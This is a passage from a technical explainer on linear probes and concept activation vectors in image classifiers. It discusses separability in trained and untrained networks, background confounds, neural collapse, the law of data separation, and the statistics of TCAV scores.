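so s = 1 means that the class is strictly separable from the rest. They repeated this in the feedforward network of every block, before and after the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. The table gives the number of classes, out of 200, for which they found a separating hyperplane, averaged over five searches.

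| Block | Untrained, before GELU | Untrained, after GELU | Trained, before GELU | Trained, after GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 65 | 7 | 177 |
| 2 | 8 | 99 | 173 | 177 |
| 3–12 | 16–47 | 101–111 | 177 | 177 |

With random weights, more than half of the classes were already strictly separable after the GELU in blocks 3 to 12. Training raised the number of strictly separable classes to 177.

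The effect of training may be smaller than this difference, because the search can miss hyperplanes that exist. Each feedforward network begins with a linear expansion, and Wei and colleagues prove that this can't change s. Yet in the untrained network, they found no separating hyperplanes before the expansion and hyperplanes for up to 47 classes after it. The search must have missed the hyperplanes for those classes before the expansion, and it may have missed others after the GELU too.

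The number of dimensions also matters. The vectors after the GELU have 76,800 numbers, and Wei and colleagues point out that 100,000 pictures are too many for every labelling to be separable automatically. But if the points were in general position, half of all labellings would be separable with 153,602 pictures, and practically all would be with 100,000. All the pictures came from the training set, because Wei and colleagues wanted to describe the geometry of those pictures, not predict performance on new ones. So the experiment shows that random weights can get much of the way to strict separability, but not how well the hyperplanes would classify new pictures.

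Duplicate pictures may explain why the search failed for 23 classes in the trained network. After the GELU, the results for these classes were identical in every block, and the best hyperplanes included 40 wrong pictures in total. This would happen if 20 pictures appeared twice in the dataset under different labels. No hyperplane can separate two identical pictures, so each pair would add one wrong picture to each of two classes. The network could also classify only one picture of each pair correctly, which would give the 99.98% training accuracy it reached. This is only a guess from the numbers, but such duplicates would be a simple case of points that are not in general position.

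Fitting the same kind of probe to an untrained copy of the network, with the same pictures and labels, shows how much of the probe's accuracy depends on the network's training. A hyperplane can largely separate colours in the pixels themselves, so a colour probe would probably be nearly as accurate on the untrained copy as on the trained network. High accuracy for "red" would then be poor evidence that the network had learned anything about red, although it would still show that "red" is easy to read from the layer.

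### Things that appear alongside the concept

Suppose a probe for "horse" does well on new pictures and much better than the same probe on an untrained network. It may still respond to grass, because grass is just as common in the new pictures of horses as in the ones used to train it.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how far a probe can get this way. They trained a probe for an object such as "horse", ran it on more pictures without horses, and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as horses. They then trained a new probe to distinguish these 50 false positives from the 50 horse-free pictures used to train the original probe, so none of the new probe's training pictures had the label "horse". They tested both probes on the same 200 held-out pictures, half of them with horses.

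The new probes averaged 74% accuracy across the 148 objects, only seven points below the original ones. The new and original probes for the same object also had similar directions, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. By comparison, the probes for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44, and probes for different objects averaged about 0.09. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that a significant part of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from things that merely tend to appear with the object.

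But some of the similarity is built into the procedure. The false positives were selected using the original probe, so they all have high projections onto its direction. The 50 pictures on the other side have low projections because the original probe had learned to classify them as negatives. Any hyperplane that separates these two groups will tend to align partly with the original one, even if the original direction was mostly noise. The probes for "sink" and "toilet" had no such link to the original probe, so they are not a fair comparison. A better comparison would start from a random direction, collect pictures that score highly on it, train a probe on those, and measure how similar the two directions are.

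The accuracy of 74% is harder to dismiss, since a probe that had only reproduced noise would get about 50% on new pictures. But this accuracy doesn't prove that the original probe relied on the background. A picture of a cow may be a false positive for "horse" because cows have legs and fur, and a probe trained on cows could then recognise horses by their bodies. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues saw features of other living animals among the false positives for "dog", while those for "car" tended to show roads and buildings. The experiment therefore shows that accuracy can't distinguish a probe trained on the concept from one trained on its look-alikes and surroundings, but it doesn't show how much of the original 81% comes from each.

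They also tried to use the false positives to clean up a direction by subtracting from the original normal its projection onto the new one. In synthetic images optimised to match the "car" direction, vegetation and pieces of road were much less prominent after this step. But if the false positives share features with the object, this step also removes some of the object.

A more direct test is to change the background. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used Broden's masks to cut the objects out of the test pictures, then placed them on random backgrounds from pictures without the object. The accuracy of the ordinary probes fell from 83% to 55%, where guessing gives 50%. (The 83% comes from five repetitions of the training, so it differs slightly from the earlier 81%.) The background clearly matters a great deal, but the probes' reliance on it may not explain the whole drop. At this depth, the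 activation at one position depends on a large part of the picture, so a new background also changes the activations at the object's position. The pasted pictures are also unlike the ones ResNet-50 was trained on.

The score of a flattened vector is a sum over positions, so we can also see which parts of a picture contribute to it. Ordinary probes for "car" often responded to wheels and pieces of road, and those for "building" often responded to the upper corners of the picture. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect that the corners show whether there is sky, and so whether the scene is outdoors.

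### Pooling and masks

Pooling the activations before training is one way to reduce a probe's reliance on background. On a 7 × 7 grid, the pooled probe has 49 times fewer weights, so it can fit fewer accidental patterns, and it can't give extra weight to the corners. Pooled probes for "building" were much less prone to the corner pattern, but some of it remained. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues think it remained because convolutional networks add a border of artificial values around their inputs, which can mark where the edges are.

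The other change is to train the probe on masks of the object, so that it gives high scores to positions inside the mask and low scores to positions outside it. Responding to the road no longer helps a probe for "car", because the road lies outside the mask.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compared these probes on ordinary test pictures and on pictures with new backgrounds, and measured what share of the positive contributions to the score fell inside the object's mask. They also tried averaging the normals of the ordinary and mask-trained probes.

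| Probe | Accuracy | Accuracy on new backgrounds | Contributions inside the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattened, ordinary | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Flattened, trained on masks | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Pooled, ordinary | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Pooled, trained on masks | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |
| Pooled, average of the two | 84.8% | 58.6% | 20.5% |

Pooling improved the ordinary probe by about two points on each of the three measures and requires nothing extra, so there seems to be little reason to flatten when probing for objects. (Using the difference between the two groups' mean activations, without fitting a classifier, did slightly worse than the ordinary probe on all three, whether flattened or pooled.) Masks helped more than pooling on new backgrounds, but they lowered ordinary accuracy a lot. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that mask-trained probes tend to rely more on textures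 that cover the whole object, such as shiny metal for "car", than on distinctive parts such as wheels. Averaging the two pooled probes kept the full accuracy and part of the gain from the masks.

All these gains are modest. The best probe was right on only 61% of the pictures with new backgrounds, and more than three quarters of its positive contributions came from outside the object. Masks also require the concept to be an object with a location in the image, so they can't be used for a concept such as "black-and-white photograph".

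More training pictures help too. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues increased the number from 10 to 250 per group, and both the ordinary and the mask-trained probes became steadily more accurate. A larger training set is more likely to include horses on beaches and pastures without horses, and a probe that relies on grass will misclassify them.

One can also add such pictures deliberately, as Zhou and colleagues did with hard negative mining. If the car probe mistakes an empty road for a car, that picture becomes a training example of "not car". Their detectors should therefore rely less on background than probes trained on randomly chosen negatives. But this only works for things that sometimes appear without the concept. If every pasture in the collection has a horse in it, there are no empty pastures to add, and held-out pictures from the same collection will not show whether the probe detects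 horses or pastures.

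## Why does training make representations separable?

The last layer of an image classifier is linear, so the network can classify its training images correctly only if the vectors entering that layer are separable by class. This explains why the classes are separable near the output, but not why they become more separable layer by layer, or why a hyperplane can also separate images with wheels or stripes from those without, even though these were never training labels.

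### What a linear last layer requires

Let h be the activation vector that enters the last layer. This layer gives each class c the score w_c · h + b_c, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. If the network classifies a picture of class k correctly, then for every other class j

w_k · h + b_k > w_j · h + b_j

which rearranges to

(w_k − w_j) · h > b_j − b_k

The inequality is reversed for a correctly classified picture of class j, so the hyperplane with normal w_k − w_j and threshold b_j − b_k separates the two classes.

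This proof assumes nothing about the pictures or the training method. If a network classifies all its training pictures correctly, every pair of classes is strictly separable in this layer. For new pictures, the proof covers only those the network gets right, and it doesn't explain why the network gets any of them right. In ResNet-50, h is the pooled vector, so the proof doesn't cover the vectors at single grid positions.

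Most classifiers learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For a picture of class k with scores s₁, s₂ and so on, this loss is

ln(1 + Σ e^(s_j − s_k))

where the sum runs over all classes j other than k. If the loss is below ln 2, or about 0.69, the sum is below 1, so class k must have the highest score. The loss never quite reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gaps between scores even after the network gets every picture right.

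A detector for a single class has to separate that class from all the others, which is a stronger requirement than separating every pair of classes. Suppose a layer has one channel, x, and three classes lie at x = −1, 0 and 1. The last layer scores them by −x, 0.5 and x.

| Picture | Score of A (−x) | Score of B (0.5) | Score of C (x) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, at −1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | A |
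| B, at 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | B |
| C, at 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | C |

The last layer classifies all three correctly, using one boundary at −0.5 to separate B from A and another at 0.5 to separate B from C. But a detector for B with a single threshold can't work, because B is at 0, between A at −1 and C at 1.

In a layer with two channels, a line could separate any one of the three classes from the other two if the classes were at the corners of a triangle. ResNet-50 has 1,000 classes and 2,048 channels, so it has enough dimensions for every class to be at its own corner, but correct classification alone doesn't guarantee this arrangement.

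### Why earlier layers improve

The loss acts directly only on the last layer, so Alain and Bengio call any separability before it a by-product. One might even expect the opposite trend, because layers can only lose information. The data processing inequality makes this precise. If Y depends on X, and Z is computed from Y alone, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. With the class label as X and two successive layers as Y and Z, the later layer can't hold more information about the label than the earlier one.

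The inequality limits what any method could read from a layer, whereas a probe can read only what a hyperplane can separate. In the example of three classes on a line, suppose the next layer has the channels ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Classes A, B and C move to (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0), which are the corners of a triangle, so a line can now separate B from the other two. Adding the channels gives |x|, which is 0 for B and 1 for A and C, so a threshold of 0.5 detects B without error.

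| | x | \|x\| |
|---|---|---|
| Total information | 1.58 bits | 0.92 bits |
| Information about "B or not B" | 0.92 bits | 0.92 bits |
| Best accuracy of one threshold for B | 2 in 3 | 3 in 3 |

Replacing x with |x| removes the difference between A and C, but it keeps the information that distinguishes B from them and lets a single threshold separate B. Classes can therefore become more separable even as the representation loses information.

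Wei and colleagues generalise this trick. They pair a channel g with its opposite, −g, so that the two cancel when added before the activation function but give |g| when added after a ReLU. They prove a minimum number of wrongly included pictures that a layer built from such pairs will exclude if the data meet certain geometric conditions. But an activation function can also undo separability. For example, a threshold can separate −1 from −2 until a ReLU turns both into 0. So a layer improves separability only if its weights position the data suitably before the activation function, and training has to find such weights.

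It is less clear why training produces separable representations throughout the network. One plausible reason is that a single layer can transform the data only to a limited extent. If the last hidden layer has to output separable classes, its input should already be close to separable, and the same reasoning applies to the layer before it. Gradient descent trains all the layers together to reduce the final loss, so any layer can lower the loss by making the classes easier for later layers to separate. This is a conjecture, and a network could in principle do most of the separation in a few layers. Masarczyk and colleagues found a long run of layers, which they call the "tunnel", that adds very little accuracy, so training does not always spread the separation over the whole network.

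### Neural collapse

Training often continues long after a network classifies every training picture correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what then happens to the vectors that enter the last layer. They trained 480 networks of three types (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven datasets, including ImageNet, with equally many pictures per class. They found four trends, which they call neural collapse:

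- The vectors of each class draw together until they almost coincide with the class mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, approach equal lengths and equal angles to one another, as far apart as possible. Three classes form an equilateral triangle and four a regular tetrahedron. With C classes, the cosine of each angle is −1/(C − 1).
- The last layer's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's mean.
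- The network's answer becomes the class whose mean is nearest.

The class means form an arrangement called a simplex, in which no class lies in the middle of the others. Let m_k be the mean of class k, measured from the overall mean and scaled to length 1. Once the classes have fully collapsed, and with picture vectors measured and scaled in the same way, every picture of class k has a projection of 1 onto m_k, and every other picture has a projection of −1/(C − 1), where C is the number of classes. A threshold of 0 therefore separates any class from all the rest. With 1,000 classes, the angles between means are slightly more than 90 degrees, so each class has a direction almost perpendicular to all the others.

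Researchers have measured neural collapse but have proved only parts of it. Papyan and colleagues prove that its first two trends imply the other two, if the last layer is the best linear classifier under a squared-error loss or the one with the widest margins. For the first two, *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) describes a series of proofs in a simplified model that lets each training picture's last-layer vector take any value. Only a picture's label matters in this model, so the same vector is best for all pictures with that label. These proofs ignore the fact that a real network has to compute the vector from the picture.

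If labels alone drive collapse, it should also happen with meaningless labels. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment that found collapse with random labels. In their own experiment, they randomly split each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in two and trained networks on the resulting 20 labels. The vectors for the training pictures first formed ten clusters and later separated into 20. Collapse can therefore make groups of training pictures separable even when only their labels distinguish them.

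Neural collapse is also a matter of degree. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that it begins before the network reaches zero training error and develops gradually afterwards. Studies disagree about whether it extends to new pictures. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022), a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not show collapse on test pictures, but Yang and colleagues cite another study that found it on test pictures and even on new classes. If the vectors of new pictures don't collapse, the simplex can't fully explain how well probes do on them.

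More collapse is not always better. Papyan and colleagues measured test accuracy when training error first reached zero and again at the end of training. It rose in 18 of 21 combinations of network and dataset and fell in three, including ResNet and DenseNet on ImageNet, which lost 1.0 and 2.7 percentage points. The median change across all 21 was a gain of 0.35 points. *Limitations of Neural Collapse* reports several settings in which more collapse on training images accompanied worse results on test images or new tasks. *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalisation* (Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues, 2023) argues that separating classes too strongly can cause overfitting.

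### The law of data separation

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, measured how classes draw together in every layer. Their measure, which they call separation fuzziness, is

D = Tr(SS_w SS_b⁺)

Here SS_w is the covariance matrix of the vectors around their class means, SS_b is the covariance matrix of the class means around the overall mean, SS_b⁺ is the pseudoinverse of SS_b, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single channel, D is the variance within classes divided by the variance between class means. If one class has the values 0 and 2 and another has 4 and 6, the variance within classes is 1 and the variance between class means is 4, so D is 0.25.

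In trained networks, He and Su found that each layer multiplies D by roughly the same factor ρ, so that after l layers

D_l ≈ ρ^l × D₀

In a plain 20-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, ρ was 0.818, so D halved about every three and a half layers. Across nine networks of different depths and training methods, the correlation between layer number and the logarithm of D was −0.997 or stronger.

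This regularity emerges during training. Before training, D may rise with depth. Early in training, the lower layers reduce D more than the upper ones, which catch up later. In the 20-layer network, the regularity began to appear after about 100 passes through the training data. It also depends on the network's design. It disappeared without batch normalisation, which gives each channel a standard mean and spread. In ResNets it held from block to block but not from layer to layer, and it did not seem to hold in BERT, a language model.

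He and Su also compared two networks with about the same training loss and accuracy. Only one followed the law, so fitting the training pictures does not require equal progress in every layer. The network that followed the law had the higher test accuracy, 23.85% against 19.67%.

D can be high when a line separates the classes perfectly, and 0 when one class cannot be linearly separated from the rest. Take one class at (0, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 4) and another at (1, 0), (3, 2) and (5, 4). The first channel minus the second is 0 throughout the first class and 1 throughout the second, so a line separates them perfectly, even though D is about 10.7, which suggests that they are badly mixed. Replacing the first channel with this difference lowers D to 0 but leaves the classes exactly as separable as before. The three classes at −1, 0 and 1 also have a D of 0 when every picture is exactly at its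 class mean, although no threshold separates the middle class from the rest.

He and Su argue that nonlinear activation functions are essential to the law because linear maps leave D roughly unchanged, and they describe the law's cause as an open question. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) proves a result about a simpler measure, the total variance within classes divided by the total variance between class means. This ratio falls at least geometrically across layers in certain trained networks without activation functions. Linear layers can't make inseparable classes separable, so the fall is not a gain in separability. The proof may explain how layers gather each class around its mean, but it doesn't explain how real networks separate classes that aren't linearly separable in the pixels.

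### Concepts that were never labels

Some concepts are separable simply because they are groups of classes. In a fully collapsed layer, we can add the directions m_k of any group of n classes. The projection onto this sum is (C − n)/(C − 1) for pictures from the group and −n/(C − 1) for all other pictures, so a threshold of 0 separates them. This works for wheeled vehicles, and equally well for classes whose names start with B. If a concept is present in every picture of some classes and absent from every picture of the others, the separability of the classes is enough to explain a successful probe, so the probe's success is not evidence that the network represents the concept itself.

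Concepts that vary within a class, such as whether a car is red or its wheels are visible, need a different explanation. One argument is that classes share evidence. Wheels help to recognise cars, buses, bicycles and tractors, so it is more efficient for a network to detect wheels once and use the result for all of them. If a direction in one layer represents the presence of wheels, the next layer can use that information directly, because it starts by taking weighted sums of its inputs.

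This argument is a conjecture about what is efficient for a network. A network can also detect wheels nonlinearly over several steps, or recognise cars without detecting wheels. The argument also doesn't explain why a network would keep information about properties that don't help it distinguish its classes. Some of these properties may be separable even without training, as classes can be in networks with random weights.

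Shared evidence also conflicts with full neural collapse. If wheels raised the projections of both cars and buses onto a common direction, the means of these classes should be closer to each other than to the mean of horses, but full collapse puts all class means at equal distances, forming a simplex. Full collapse would also give every training picture of a car the same vector, so no probe could distinguish these pictures by the car's color or by whether its wheels were visible. The argument from shared evidence is therefore more convincing for layers before the last one, or for networks whose collapse is incomplete.

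### Recovering what produced the picture

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, offer a proof that training on class labels can make other properties linearly readable. They assume that a few hidden quantities, such as an object's size, position and colour, determine each picture. If training recovers these latent variables up to a linear map, one can read each variable by projecting h onto some direction, and a concept such as "large" becomes a threshold on the projection for size.

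The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The latent variables form a vector z of length 1 in d dimensions, and h also has d dimensions.
- Each class c has a centre v_c, and its pictures form a round cluster around it, with probability proportional to e^(κ v_c · z). A larger κ means a tighter cluster.
- The class centres do not all lie on one hyperplane, which requires at least d + 1 classes.
- Different values of z always give different pictures.
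- Training finds the lowest possible loss over the whole distribution of pictures, not just over a finite training set.

The core of the argument is short. At the lowest possible loss, the network's output probabilities equal the true probabilities of the classes. For two equally common classes c and a, the logarithm of the ratio of these true probabilities is κ(v_c − v_a) · z. In the network, the same logarithm is the difference between two scores, β(w_c − w_a) · h, where β is a learned scale and the last layer has no thresholds. The two must be equal:

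β(w_c − w_a) · h = κ(v_c − v_a) · z

This holds for every pair of classes, which gives a system of linear equations connecting h and z. Because the class centres don't all lie on one hyperplane, the equations determine each of h and z as a linear function of the other.

Reizinger and colleagues tested this on artificial data with known latent variables. They fitted a linear function to predict z from h and measured how much of the variation in z it explained on new data, where 100% would be perfect recovery.

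| Latent dimensions | Classes | Clusters | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | κ = 10 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 100 | κ = 10 | 97.2% |
| 20 | 100 | κ = 10 | 82.1% |
| 5 | 10 | κ = 10 | 97.5% |
| 5 | 100 | κ = 50 | 65.5% |
| 5 | 100 | Laplace distribution | 85.4% |

Recovery was nearly perfect in the easiest cases and remained fairly good when the clusters had a different shape. But it was much worse with 20 latent variables, and photographs probably depend on many more. Recovery dropped most when the clusters were tighter, and Reizinger and colleagues suggest that this is because of how samples overlap around each centre.

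Another possible reason is that tight clusters make most labels nearly certain. When clusters overlap, the right answer for a picture may be 70% horse and 30% cow, and the network has to encode z to get such probabilities right. If almost every picture clearly belongs to one class, the network can output probabilities close to 0 and 1, and it learns little from those pictures about differences within a class. Roughly the same is true of a large network that fits every label in a finite training set, which is the setting where Papyan and colleagues observed collapse. The proof and full collapse therefore describe different conditions. They can't both hold exactly for the same pictures in the same layer, because h can't encode z and also be identical for all pictures of a class.

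The evidence from images is more mixed. Reizinger and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to predict only the category of objects in simple pictures, then fitted linear functions to predict other properties from either the pixels or the network's representation. For object size in the Shapes 3D dataset, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.21 with the pixels and 0.99 with the representation. For vertical position in real photographs from the MPI 3D dataset, it rose only from 0.44 to 0.71. These comparisons don't include an untrained network, so part of the gain may come from the architecture. Reizinger and colleagues also left out periodic properties, such as full rotations, because these may not fit along a straight line.

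They then used a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet to predict properties that people had annotated in its images. Most of the linear classifiers did significantly better than guessing, but some properties, such as whether an image is unusually dark or bright, were also readable from the pixels or an untrained network. This result is much weaker than the nearly perfect recovery that follows from the proof's assumptions. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that the annotated properties are probably not the true latent variables, so the test supports the general idea more than the theorem.

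### What survives within a class

Yang and colleagues tested whether collapse erases differences within a class. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as "airplane and dog" and "cat and ship", and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels. The network collapsed by the usual measures, with its training vectors forming five tight clusters arranged as a simplex. But each cluster contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes and remained visible even after 1,000 passes through the training data.

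To measure how much had survived, Yang and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to divide each of the five groups in two, without using the original labels. They then trained a linear probe on the network's vectors with the ten resulting labels. The probe identified the original classes in test pictures with over 93% accuracy, about as well as the same kind of network trained on all ten labels. (They had to match the clusters to class names afterwards and chose the best match.)

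Representations can nearly collapse and still separate well because separability doesn't depend on scale. Two groups that are 0.01 apart with a spread of 0.001 are as separable as two groups that are 10 apart with a spread of 1. Measures of collapse compare the spread within a class with the distances between classes, so they can be close to zero even when the small differences left within a class are perfectly ordered. A probe trained by gradient descent may still fail to separate groups this close together if training stops early.

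Differences between classes seem to survive training better when the classes look different. Yang and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 to predict the 20 official groups of CIFAR-100, each of which contains five similar classes. In two-dimensional maps of the vectors, bicycles and motorcycles were visibly separate from buses, trains and pickup trucks, but were mixed with each other. Crabs and lobsters were also mixed together. When the classes were grouped at random, they were much better separated. The maps can't rule out that a hyperplane in the full space would separate bicycles from motorcycles.

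This fits the idea that the network keeps traces of the evidence it used. It is hard to recognise "airplane or dog" without using different evidence for airplanes and dogs, and different evidence produces different vectors. Bicycles and motorcycles share much of their evidence. We can infer less from the experiment about the colour of a car, which a network could ignore from the start, although Kim and colleagues found that colours remain easy to read in high layers.

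Yang and colleagues prove a version of their result for a network with one hidden layer. The data come from four clusters, two for each label, and after training, vectors from the same cluster are much closer to each other than to vectors from the other cluster with the same label. However, the proof requires far more input dimensions than training examples. With their example settings, 1,000 training examples would require over two billion dimensions. In experiments on the merged CIFAR-10 classes, they observed the finer clusters in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and the strength of the clusters depended on the training settings. One therefore has to test each network to find out which differences within classes it preserves.

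## How does a separating hyperplane become a concept detector?

A separating hyperplane becomes a concept detector when we treat its normal as the concept's direction and an activation's projection onto that normal as a measure of how strongly the concept is present. People usually also want to know whether the network uses the concept, for example whether stripes affect its recognition of zebras. Separability doesn't show this, so Kim and colleagues added a test of how the class score changes when the activations move along the normal.

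### From separation to use

The argument for concept detectors starts from a low held-out error, which shows that a hyperplane separates pictures with stripes from those without, at least for pictures like those tested.

A network can also compute the rule w · x > b. A unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and often applies a ReLU. With weights w and constant −b, it outputs ReLU(w · x − b), which is positive when w · x > b, the condition for "striped", and zero otherwise. So if a hyperplane separates images that contain a concept from those that don't, a single unit in the next layer could detect the concept.

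This holds less well for the flattened activations that Kim and colleagues use, because a filter in the next layer usually covers only a small patch of the grid. Such a filter can apply a hyperplane fitted to single positions, but not one fitted to the whole flattened block. Even where the next layer could compute the rule, its trained weights may be nothing like w.

Researchers also treat the projection as a measure of how strongly a concept is present, so that a patch with a projection of 4.2 counts as more car-like than one with 3.2. Separability gives only weak support for this, because the classifier learns from yes-or-no labels. Nothing in its training requires a picture with more stripes to have a larger projection. Logistic regression converts the projection into the probability that the label is "striped", which can be high even for a faint but unmistakable pattern.

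Kim and colleagues took pictures that hadn't been used to train the classifier, sorted them by the cosine similarity between their activations and a concept's direction, and checked the ordering by eye. Of the pictures of stripes, the three most similar to the direction for "CEO" showed pinstripes, which illustrates that a direction can respond to things that merely accompany a concept. They also optimised random images to match the directions for knitted texture, corgis and Siberian huskies, and the results resembled those concepts. The extremes of the projection therefore seem meaningful, but this doesn't show that the values in between measure the concept's strength.

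Finally, the network's output has to depend on the projection, and separability is no evidence that it does. Suppose the direction (0.6, 0.8) perfectly separates striped images from the rest, and the layer above scores a class with the weights (4, −3). Moving the activations along the direction changes the class score by 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0 per unit, so the score doesn't depend on the projection. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the classifier's accuracy to judge whether a network encodes a concept, and a separate sensitivity measure to judge whether the network uses it.

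### Testing with concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues call their method Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV. To test whether stripes matter for zebras, one would:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of counterexamples, usually random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier to separate the two sets.
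4. Take the normal of its hyperplane, pointing towards the striped side, and scale it to length 1. This is the concept activation vector (CAV), v.
5. For each picture of a zebra, compute how fast the "zebra" score changes as the activations move along v.
6. Count the share of zebra pictures for which the score rises.

Let f(x) be the layer's activations for picture x, and let h_k be the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the score for class k before the softmax. The sensitivity in step 5 is the directional derivative

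S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h_k(f(x) + εv) − h_k(f(x))] / ε
= ∇h_k(f(x)) · v

where the gradient ∇h_k lists how fast the class score changes with each activation. The share in step 6 is the TCAV score:

TCAV = (number of pictures of class k with S(x) > 0) / (number of pictures of class k)

Neither formula includes the threshold b. The method measures how a small step in the striped direction would change the score, not whether the zebra pictures are on the striped side of the hyperplane.

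The simplest case is a linear output layer with weights w. Its gradient is w for every picture, so the sensitivity is w · v. Let v = (0.6, 0.8). A class with weights (2, 1) has a sensitivity of 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0, and one with weights (−1, 0.5) has −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2. Every picture of the first class has a positive sensitivity and every picture of the second a negative one, so their TCAV scores are 1 and 0. A single CAV in such a layer can't give any other score. The same is true of the last block of ResNet-50, because only averaging and a linear layer come after it.

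With nonlinear layers above, the gradient can differ from picture to picture. Suppose the class score is

h(a) = 2 × ReLU(a₁ − 1) − ReLU(a₂ − 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are the activations of the two channels. A ReLU has a slope of 1 when its input is positive and 0 when it is negative, so the gradient depends on which channels exceed 1.

| Activations | Gradient | Sensitivity to v = (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
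| (3, 0.5) | (2, 0) | 1.2 |
| (3, 2) | (2, −1) | 0.4 |
| (0.5, 3) | (0, −1) | −0.8 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | 0 |

Two of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.5. The values 1.2 and 0.4 count equally, and 0 counts the same as −0.8. A high TCAV score therefore means that moving toward the concept raises the class score for most pictures of the class, though not necessarily by much. Kim and colleagues note that one could use the size of the sensitivities instead.

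A positive sensitivity doesn't guarantee that the class becomes more likely, because other classes' scores may rise faster. In the linear example, subtracting (4, 0) from the weights of both classes gives (−2, 1) and (−5, 0.5). For any picture, both scores change by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities stay the same. But the sensitivities become −0.4 and −2.6, and the first class's TCAV score drops from 1 to 0. The difference between the sensitivities stays at 2.2, so using the difference between two class scores in place of h_k would avoid the problem. The problem may matter little in practice, because ordinary gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss leaves the average of the class weights near its starting value, which is usually close to zero. A class's sensitivity then shows roughly how it compares with the average class.

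Each TCAV score also applies to one layer, not the whole network. Nicolson and colleagues call two CAVs in different layers consistent if adding one to the lower layer's activations always has the same effect as adding the other to the upper layer's. A single ReLU between the layers can make this impossible. Adding 1 to an activation of 3 raises the ReLU's output by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −3 has no effect, so no single vector added to the upper layer's activations can match both effects. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers. Kim and colleagues did this for GoogLeNet, an early version of Inception, and found that textures such as "striped" influenced the "zebra" score even in earlier layers.

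### Guarding against meaningless directions

Even random pictures give a CAV, and therefore a TCAV score. To filter out meaningless results, Kim and colleagues train the classifier many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random counterexamples each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. This is the neutral value because a direction unrelated to the class is equally likely to raise or lower the class's score. They also halve the significance threshold to correct for testing two hypotheses.

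The test removed at least one misleading result. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high TCAV score for zebras, but its CAVs failed the test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept for zebras.

Even with 500 runs, the test is fairly easy to pass. Each run in a linear output layer gives a score of 0 or 1, and at the usual 5% significance level, halved by the correction, the average only has to be above about 0.55 or below about 0.45.

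Another weakness is that the concept pictures stay the same in every run. Suppose the "concept" set is 30 random pictures, and the CAV is the difference between the mean activations of the two sets. In a linear output layer, the sensitivity is positive whenever the mean of the fixed set is further along the class's weight vector than the mean of the new batch of counterexamples. If each batch also has 30 pictures, the share of runs in which this happens is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, depending on which pictures are in the fixed set. About nine in ten such meaningless sets would therefore pass the test. The figure would differ for other classifiers and layers, but the problem is general, because repeating the training with new counterexamples can't reveal an accident in the choice of concept pictures. A stricter check would be to run the whole procedure on many random sets in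 place of the concept set and see whether the real concept's average score is outside their range.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied how much the results depend on the random counterexamples. They proved, under some assumptions, that the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/N as the number N of counterexamples grows. Their experiments with N between 10 and 300 agreed, for several image networks and for text and tabular data. But in most settings the variance of the TCAV score stopped falling as N grew. They attribute this to borderline pictures, whose sensitivities are so close to zero that a tiny change in the CAV can flip their sign. Each flip counts fully in the score. Averaging the score over s separate runs reduces its variance in proportion to 1/s, so they recommend many runs with a modest number of counterexamples each.

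Schnoor, Said and colleagues prefer to train one CAV on all the examples and replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth one. Each picture contributes

Φ(S(x) / τ(x))

where τ(x) is the standard deviation of the picture's sensitivity across repeated samples of examples, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This rises from 0 through 0.5 to 1 as the sensitivity goes from clearly negative through zero to clearly positive. In the linear example, suppose each of the CAV's two numbers varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. The class with a sensitivity of 2.0 still scores 1.00, but the one with −0.2 scores 0.19 instead of 0, since its sign is uncertain.

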